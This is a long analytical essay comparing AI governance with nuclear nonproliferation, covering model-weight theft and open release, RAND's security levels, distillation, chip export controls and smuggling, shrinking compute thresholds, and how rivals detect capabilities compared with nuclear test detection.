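A strategy that requires state ownership of AI would need governments to take over models that companies now own. Governments could do this, at a high price, for every model except those whose weights are already public.

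## Copying, theft and release of model weights

A trained model is a file, so it can be copied without removing the original. Stealing fissile material, by contrast, leaves its owner with less of it. Once other people have downloaded a model, a government cannot take it back, even by taking over the company that developed it.

### A terabyte and a lump of uranium

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. It fits on a portable drive the size of a wallet, and a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second can send it in a little over two hours. Some models are larger, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026 and which has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. At one byte each, those weights would take just over six hours to send over the same connection.

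The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. A second state that wants this material has to steal it or make its own, and making it at 90 per cent enrichment takes about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium and 4,800 separative work units. If someone stole the uranium, an audit would show that it was missing. If someone copies a developer's model weights, the developer still has all of them and may never find out.

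States can also get nuclear material back. During the Cold War the United States supplied other countries with highly enriched uranium to fuel research reactors. American officials later judged this fuel dangerous and arranged to bring much of it back. Countries that had returned their fuel could no longer lose or misuse it. Nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, because one remaining copy is enough to make any number of new ones.

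### What spies took from the bomb programmes

Spies mostly copied information from nuclear programmes. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed that design closely. The Soviets spent much of the four years in between finding uranium, building a reactor and extracting plutonium. Historians usually estimate that spying saved them a year or two.

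Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received drawings of a Chinese warhead. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it had the warhead drawings and a large stock of centrifuge parts, but no material for a bomb. It handed over the equipment and the drawings. Investigators then found digital plans for a smaller warhead on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network. The Swiss government had the files destroyed, but nobody could rule out other copies.

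Bomb designs therefore spread much as model weights do and are just as hard to recall, but a design without fissile material is not a bomb. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare an AI chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant and training to enrichment. On this analogy, the weights correspond to the enriched uranium, the product of the expensive step. Hatz cites their point that released weights have no nuclear parallel. They argue that knowing how a weapon works has often not been enough to build one, whereas a person with moderate machine-learning skill who obtains the weights can skip the enormous computation used in training.

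Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate of under half a cent for running it on a thousand tokens, which are pieces of words. At that price, $78 million would pay for running the model on about 12 trillion words. The copier also needs to know the model's architecture, which is how the weights fit together, but RAND thinks people might be able to infer it from the weights.

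Model weights do nothing without chips to run them on, much as enriched uranium cannot explode without the rest of a bomb. But anyone who holds the weights can copy them at will, which is not possible with uranium.

The techniques that developers use to make models more capable are a closer counterpart to what Fuchs passed on than model weights are. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of these techniques can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A developer can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its methods are spread across code, documents and the memories of its staff. Like a bomb design, a stolen method leaves the expensive step undone, because the recipient still has to train a model with it. A method is therefore nearly useless to a terrorist group, but a state with plenty of chips might prefer it to the weights, since a good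 method improves every model the state trains from then on.

### Theft, leaks, open release and distillation

Thieves who take model weights usually keep quiet about it, so public cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. One AI case that did become public involved know-how rather than weights. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres.

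A leak makes the weights available to everyone. RAND counts one clear case of an irreversible leak of a leading model, and a second that is debatable. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them on an internet forum. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's older models. Both developers had already shared the weights with outsiders, so these cases are weak evidence of how well a laboratory can protect weights that it never shares.

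Open release, which the developer chooses, is by far the most common way for strong models to spread. Recent examples include GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fearing that the supplier will change or withdraw it. Researchers can also do safety work that requires the weights. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, points out that the developer permanently gives up the power to monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model.

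Supporters of open release argue that it also helps defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

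Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without access to its weights. Laboratories do this legitimately with their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google reported distillation the same month, and Google described one attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

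On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency took up the complaint, naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy and alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports.

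Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the episode to argue for the chip export controls it already supported. But its evidence is fairly specific. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and watched MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

How much the copiers gained is less clear. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 750 million tokens and MiniMax's 13 million would total 65 billion, while developers pre-train leading models on trillions. Training on this much text can improve a model's reasoning or coding, but the copier must already have a capable model and the chips to train it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also concedes that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington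 Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Distillation is closer to learning a rival's methods than to stealing its uranium. The developer can interrupt distillation by closing accounts, but that doesn't stop anyone from using weights they have already copied.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a thief gains by stealing a closed model depends on how good the free, downloadable models are. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of the best open models behind the best closed ones at about three months. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or eight points on Epoch's capabilities index. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, an eight-point gain would take nearly seven months, so the best closed models must have been improving unusually fast.

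The lag looks longer in cyberattack skills. AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws, and it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such simulations and they include no active defenders.

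In AISI's tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months, so it seems to have shrunk. But AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months, but it used different tests, so its figure doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

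When models improve quickly, an open model can be only a short time behind closed models and still be much less capable. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it was released, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". CAISI compared it with the best closed models of the day, whereas AISI estimated how long ago closed models had been at GLM-5.2's level, so both findings can be true.

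The lag could also grow if distillation is keeping it short. Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. If that is right, better detection of fraudulent accounts would slow the open models' progress, but it would make little difference if the laboratories owe their progress mainly to their own engineering.

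### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL) for model weights by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | What the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Skilled individuals; hacker groups with no particular target |
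| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the leading cyber powers | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most |

The model's size helps the defender. At SL4, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system where the weights are stored. A limit of ten megabits a second would lengthen the transfer of a terabyte from two hours to more than nine days, giving guards and monitoring software much more time to notice it. That limit would still allow about 200,000 words of answers a second, but a company with hundreds of millions of users sends out far more. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others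 thought them ineffective and harmful to ordinary use.

They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Some insisted that a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

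In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". Among many other measures, it would require storing the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. Copies that serve customers would be exempt, but the equipment to protect them properly did not yet exist. A nuclear state faces less of a conflict between security and use, because a warhead in a guarded bunker still deters. An AI developer that tightens security loses business and slows its research, and also spends money on guards and equipment.

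*Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, points out that laboratories do not publish their RAND security levels. Anthropic partly indicated its level in May 2025, when it adopted a security standard roughly equal to SL3, meant to protect against criminal groups and most insiders but not the most capable states. Work on the highest level, SL5, has begun since RAND's report. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in 2026, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach that level. The study's forecast was that some of the measures would take years.

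### What an escaped copy is worth later

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are stolen or released, but how much lasting harm it does depends on what the holder wants to do with it. Running one copy takes modest equipment. A terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each and which anyone can rent for a few dollars an hour apiece. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 in computing with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A state that wants the model to do the work of 100,000 analysts needs far more chips, which it must obtain separately.

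Stolen models also lose their value faster than stolen uranium. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a bomb-maker could use it equally well today or in 2056. If open models continue to trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, a state that steals the best closed model gains about that much time before it could download a rough equivalent. That head start might matter a great deal in a war but very little in a ten-year rivalry.

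The thief also gets the model without the people who built it. Running the model takes only moderate skill, but building a better one takes researchers, data and another round of training. When the developer releases its next version, the thief has to break in again to keep up.

These limits protect much less against harms that require a fixed level of ability, few chips and only one success. Help with making a biological weapon is the clearest example. A model that can guide someone through the hard steps will still be able to do so after better models appear. The pathogen will be no less deadly, and vaccines and disease monitoring improve much more slowly than AI does. A small dictatorship that wants to read its citizens' messages also has little need for the latest model.

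An old copy can also still work against targets that are slow to update their software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Firefox updates itself within days or weeks, but many hospitals and small firms run software that nobody has updated for years, so a model of today's ability could remain dangerous to them for years.

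For harms of this kind, terrorists and criminals matter more than rival great powers, and keeping weights from them takes less security. In the strategy proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, securing weights is meant to keep them from terrorists and criminals, while deterrence is meant to restrain the superpowers. RAND puts the security needed against well-funded terrorist groups at security level 3 (SL3), well below the level it called impossible in 2024. But if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, its copy may be less secure than the developer's, and a leak of that copy would make the model available to everyone.

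## Computer chips as a substitute for fissile material

Anyone can copy model weights, training methods and text from the internet at almost no cost, so people who want to control AI through one of its inputs usually choose chips. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. A chokepoint is a necessary, scarce input held by so few that controlling it gives control of the technology. Supporters of chip controls hope that chips could serve as a chokepoint for AI, as fissile material does for nuclear weapons.

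### Why fissile material is a chokepoint

Every nuclear weapon still requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, despite advances in design. Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin. The hard steps are enrichment and reprocessing, which take large plants, years of work and equipment that supplier countries watch. Inspectors can measure the product by weighing it and identify it by its radiation, because each isotope emits gamma rays of particular energies. Highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive, though, so a thief can hide a few kilograms behind lead.

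The amount of fissile material a bomb needs hardly changes, so the IAEA can work with fixed figures. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of a material that might be enough for a bomb. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as oxide |
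| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as oxide |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3 to 12 months |

These quantities allow for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and in 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled state could get the same explosion from about three. A better design needs less material because it compresses it more. Critical mass falls with the square of density, so doubling the metal's density cuts its critical mass to a quarter. But explosives can compress metal only so far, and by Cochran and Paine's figures, fifty years of work on bomb design had only halved the amount of plutonium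 needed.

A fixed requirement also makes breakout time easy to calculate. Analysts divide the enrichment work a state still has to do by the work its centrifuges can do in a year. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 4,800 separative work units. The 2015 nuclear agreement left Iran enriching with about 5,000 basic centrifuges, each doing roughly one unit a year, so its breakout time was about a year. By June 2025 Iran had better centrifuges and a stock already enriched to 60 per cent. On Holdren's figures, it could then in theory have enriched enough uranium for a first bomb in less than a day. The calculation leaves out the time needed to build the weapon, but other governments can use it to work out how quickly they would have to respond.

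### Chips measured against uranium

Sastry and colleagues liken chips to centrifuges and training to enrichment. They add in an appendix that both production chains are slow and expensive and that outsiders could in principle monitor both. An inspector who knows how much uranium-235 a state has can calculate the maximum size of its arsenal, because each bomb uses 25 kilograms. Chips, however, can be reused after a training run, so the number a state owns limits how fast it can train and run models but not how many models it can have.

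Chips are fairly easy to count but much harder to find once hidden. A regulator could give each one a tamper-proof identity number and track it from the factory to the data centre, as nuclear inspectors do with some equipment and materials. But Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect at ports than fissile material because they are not radioactive, and that many nuclear inspection methods depend on matching radiation to the known properties of uranium and plutonium. Inspectors could detect a large data centre by its electricity use, but servers in a crate look like other electronics.

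The strongest case for chips as a substitute for fissile material is that they have fewer suppliers. Each dual-use item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate their nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most advanced chips, and Nvidia dominates their design. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses the same counts to argue that the supply chain for frontier AI is more concentrated than the one for fissile material.

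The counts cover rather different goods. The nuclear list includes special steels, carbon fibre and machine tools, which ordinary industries also buy and none of which is enough to make a bomb. An enrichment plant is a fairer counterpart to a TSMC factory, and little more than a dozen countries have one. Belfield's conclusion still holds, but the gap is narrower than 59 to one.

A product can also be plentiful when it has few suppliers. No enrichment plant sells bomb-grade uranium on the open market, whereas chip companies sell as many chips as they can make. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of a single family of AI chips at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

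### Whether suppliers can keep anyone out

Horowitz and Kahn say in AI Frontiers that AI has no input that can be kept from others the way plutonium or enriched uranium can. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They think chips don't meet this condition because smugglers already get them into China, and because Chinese companies have strong reasons to copy the machines and factories that make them and will have time to do so.

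They overstate how well fissile material meets their own test. They attribute its scarcity to finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but uranium is common, and Pakistan and North Korea both enriched it against the suppliers' wishes. The suppliers controlled a difficult industrial process, which delayed determined states but did not stop them. Making advanced chips is also a difficult industrial process, and perhaps a harder one to copy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that had not yet produced a working chip.

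Their argument is stronger on substitutes. Better algorithms can partly replace additional chips, but nothing can replace plutonium. Belfield assumes instead that progress will continue to come largely from more compute. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and he thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ possible by 2030. The data centre for such a run would use as much electricity as a city of a million people. No university or start-up could pay for it, and governments would need to supervise only five to ten companies. He accepts that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. The two sides therefore differ mainly on the empirical question of whether the abilities that matter will continue to require the largest computers.

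### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

The nuclear regime has never faced smuggling on the scale that chip controls face. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Mismatched trade figures can have innocent causes, such as goods that travel through a third port. But if smuggling explains the gap of roughly $3 billion, and each chip with its share of a server costs $40,000, about 75,000 chips were smuggled. By comparison, the largest publicly known seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium, in St Petersburg and Prague in 1994, were about three kilograms each, roughly an eighth of a significant quantity.

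Customs officers seem to stop very little of this trade. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that had been declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a second case in October. Together, the two consignments were worth about one per cent of the suspected $3 billion. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips on their websites, and one that offered to ship servers from Malaysia to Russia.

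A Chinese company can also use a chip without importing it, by renting time on a data centre in Malaysia over the internet, whereas nobody can make a bomb from uranium that stays in another country's plant. But renting also helps the controller, because the owner can cut off a customer without having to recover the chips. On 19 November 2026 the United States introduced a rule on such rentals. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau presents it as a way to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Advanced chips bound for Malaysia,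 Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

China's own chips have not made up the difference. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China is also more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply chain, according to Epoch research that Stewart summarises in *The Epoch Brief*. The American government has not always wanted to deny China advanced chips, however. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

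Stockpiled chips have weakened the effect of export controls. In 2025 officials told CSIS that Huawei had obtained, through intermediaries, more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) made by TSMC. But a stock of chips loses value much faster than uranium does. Epoch AI found that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold because newer chips suit that work better. At those rates, a country that started with a tenth of each and could add nothing would have 1.5 per cent of the world's computing capacity after two years, and about half a per cent of its capacity to run agents.

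### A requirement that keeps shrinking

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, and that developers then learn each year to reach the same ability with a sixth of the compute. After t years the ability takes

C(t) = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

operations, or about 3 × 10²⁴ after two years. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, 10,000 of them would need 290 days for the original run. The table gives the number that could match it in the same time later on, with a slower rate of improvement for comparison.

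| Years later | Operations needed, threefold gain a year | Operations needed, sixfold gain a year | H100s for a 290-day run, sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 280 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 46 |

Any fixed limit on computing weakens in the same way. Under the new American rule, a Chinese company may rent the computing power of 760 chips, which would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, the same computing power could produce a model as capable as one that now requires 10²⁶ operations in three and a half months.

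The sixfold yearly fall in required compute is an assumption, but not an extreme one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the compute, on Epoch AI's rough estimates, though one pair of models is weak evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a design that cuts compute by a factor of four at 10²⁵ operations cuts it by only about a tenth at 10²⁰. Small developers would therefore gain less than the leaders. The fall from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁴ operations covers a much narrower range than his example, so this effect probably slows the decline in the table without stopping it.

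On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Steady growth in training compute from GPT-4 to the run that Belfield thought possible in 2030 would have passed 10²⁷ operations in 2026. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ on its own can miss capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, although it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

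The strongest models may be exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, took more computation to train. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and training methods have since become three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. Both the operation count and the efficiency gain are guesses. If they are roughly right, a compute limit could still hold back the year's best models when it no longer held back those just below them.

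A regulator also has to decide which part of training to measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a limit based on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training begins. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but Radar Digital gives their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index as 130, 133 and 140. The difference came from post-training, which a limit on pre-training alone would not count. A limit on total compute would count it, because post-training also uses chips.

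Running a model is getting cheaper too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but less than fivefold a year two years later. Earlier estimates in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Prices are an imperfect guide to how many chips a task takes, because they also fall when competition reduces a company's early profits.

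Belfield expected the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to rise over time, while Anthropic wants to lower it. A regulator that wants to watch only the leading developers has to raise the threshold as they train larger models. A regulator that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower it about sixfold a year, because reaching that ability takes less and less computation, and would soon be regulating universities and small firms. If that rate somehow lasted for five years, a single H100 could complete in about a year the training that had taken 10,000 of them 290 days.

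Sastry and colleagues advise governments not to regulate small-scale computing or consumer chips, partly to protect privacy. They accept that many abilities, including risky ones, will therefore become available on hardware that nobody controls, as some already have. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

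### What chip control can buy

On time, the two camps are closer than they sound. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give a country a window before its competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls may decide when an ability spreads and to whom, and can't decide whether it spreads. A rough formula gives the length of the delay. If controls hold a rival to 1/k of the leader's training compute, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year for both, the rival reaches the leader's present level after

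t = ln k / ln g

years. A developer with 7 per cent of the leader's compute has a k of about 14, so it would be a year and a half behind at a sixfold rate and nearly two and a half years behind at a threefold rate. Controls therefore buy less time when research is going quickly, which is when governments would most want it. The best open models trail by only four to seven months, less than the formula gives, perhaps because their developers learn from the leaders' outputs and because the leaders do not spend all their compute on one training run. The delay would be longer if the leaders kept their best methods secret.

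Chip control has a more lasting effect on how much AI a country can run. Models need chips for every answer they give, and efficiency gains that reach everyone leave each country's share of the total unchanged. Stewart reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be running worldwide on cheap models. A country with a twentieth of the world's chips could run about 100 million of them, against 1.9 billion elsewhere. That would be a serious handicap in weapons research or in a race to find and repair software flaws, but not for a terrorist group that needs only one copy of one model.

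The nuclear regime aims at exclusion, but in AI this is possible only for the most capable models and only for a while. Suppliers that cooperate and enforce their rules can probably stop a state from training the largest model of the year. They have much less chance of withholding an ability that someone reached two years earlier. At the sixfold yearly rate, a training run that once took 10,000 H100s would take 280 two years later, which fit into 35 ordinary eight-chip servers. Malaysian customs found 72 servers in the one consignment they caught in June.

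## How rivals learn what the other side can do

Counting a rival's chips shows roughly how large a model it could train, but not how good a model it has. With nuclear weapons, a test explosion reveals what a rival has built. The same explosion proves to the builders that the device works, alerts other governments that they have it, and shows the public what it does. An AI developer, by contrast, can confirm that a model works without alerting anyone.

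### The first Soviet test

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The historian Michael Gordin said in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010) that builders can know a nuclear device works only by destroying it. The test used up the only bomb the Soviets had. Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the project, immediately telephoned an observer who had watched American tests in 1946 and, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, shouted, "Did it look like the American one?" The Americans had invited foreign guests to those tests, which helped the Soviets recognise their own success.

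The Soviets kept their test secret because they did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its weapons work (Burr 2009). But they could not hide the fallout. When a bomb explodes near the ground, its fireball sucks up dust. The radioactive remains of the split atoms condense on the dust, and high winds carry it across oceans. American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska carried filters to catch it.

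On 3 September an aircraft filter exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet registered 85 radioactive counts a minute. That was above the alert level of 50, which the Air Force had lowered from 100 a month earlier, as Gordin notes in *To Catch a Bug* (2009). The system had already produced 111 false alarms. But a second filter from the same aircraft registered 153 counts a minute, and over the next two weeks crews flew 92 extra flights and brought back more than 500 radioactive samples, according to the account Northrup and Rock later wrote for the CIA's classified journal.

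By 7 September chemists had found isotopes that only fission could have produced in such amounts, but the source could have been a bomb or a reactor accident. To find out which, they dated the fission by comparing isotopes that decay at different rates. Molybdenum-99 loses half its atoms every 2.75 days and zirconium-95 every 64 days, so the ratio of the first to the second halves about every 2.9 days. Different pairs of isotopes would give different dates for a reactor, which builds up fission products over months, but the same date for a bomb, which makes them all at once. Hewlett and Duncan report in *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, that samples from across the northern hemisphere agreed in composition and age, which pointed to one large reaction. On 19 September a panel under the scientist Vannevar Bush unanimously found the evidence consistent with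 an atomic bomb. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, 25 days after it happened.

Some of the most senior officials were still unconvinced. When an aide told Louis Johnson, the Defense Secretary, that 95 per cent of the experts accepted the evidence, Johnson sided with the other 5 per cent. Truman held back the announcement partly because Britain was devaluing the pound and partly because he "wanted to be sure", according to an aide's notes published with the National Security Archive's *Statement by the President* (1949). In his statement, he referred to "an atomic explosion" and avoided the word "bomb". Although his government had announced three Soviet explosions by early 1953, he told a reporter then, just after leaving office, "I am not convinced they have the bomb", as quoted in Time's *Of A-Bombs & Squirrel Heads*.

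### Modern monitoring and untested arsenals

Most later tests took place underground, where rock traps the debris, so seismometers now do much of the work. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake slides blocks of rock past each other, and the two produce different mixtures of waves. The strength of the waves gives a rough estimate of the bomb's energy. For hard rock, seismologists use formulas such as

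m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the energy in kilotons of TNT. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a magnitude of about 4.1, which gives a third of a kiloton. Its sixth, in 2017, reached about 6.1, or 160 kilotons. Other stations sniff the air for particles and for gases such as xenon-133, which can seep out of the rock and prove that an explosion was nuclear.

The CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, also monitors sound waves in the oceans and the atmosphere. More than 90 per cent of its 337 planned facilities are running, and they detected all six tests that North Korea declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports no known major failure in this network, although a missed test might never become known.

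A state can also build nuclear weapons without any clear test. Israel has probably had them since the late 1960s but neither confirms nor denies this. Outsiders rely on testimony from inside the programme, above all from Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at the Dimona nuclear site who gave photographs to a British newspaper in 1986. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before disclosing them in 1993. They used the Hiroshima design, which needs no full test, so Gordin's rule is too strong for bombs of that type.

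On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. A White House panel concluded the signal was probably not nuclear and might have come from a tiny meteoroid striking the satellite. Scientists at Los Alamos and the Naval Research Laboratory thought it was a bomb. Many historians suspect an Israeli test, but the question remains unsettled.

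Israel's secrecy has weakened its deterrence little because its neighbours believe it has nuclear weapons. The secrecy also had limits, since American spy planes photographed the construction at Dimona before the reactor ran. Outsiders assessing an unreleased AI model are in much the same position. They can see some of the developer's buildings and hear from some of its staff, but they have no equivalent of a nuclear test to confirm what they suspect.

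### What a developer can find out in private

Developers learn what a model can do through evaluations, which are sets of tasks they run on their own computers. These tests use only computing time and leave no trace that a foreign sensor could detect, so a laboratory could run thousands in a week without any outsider noticing.

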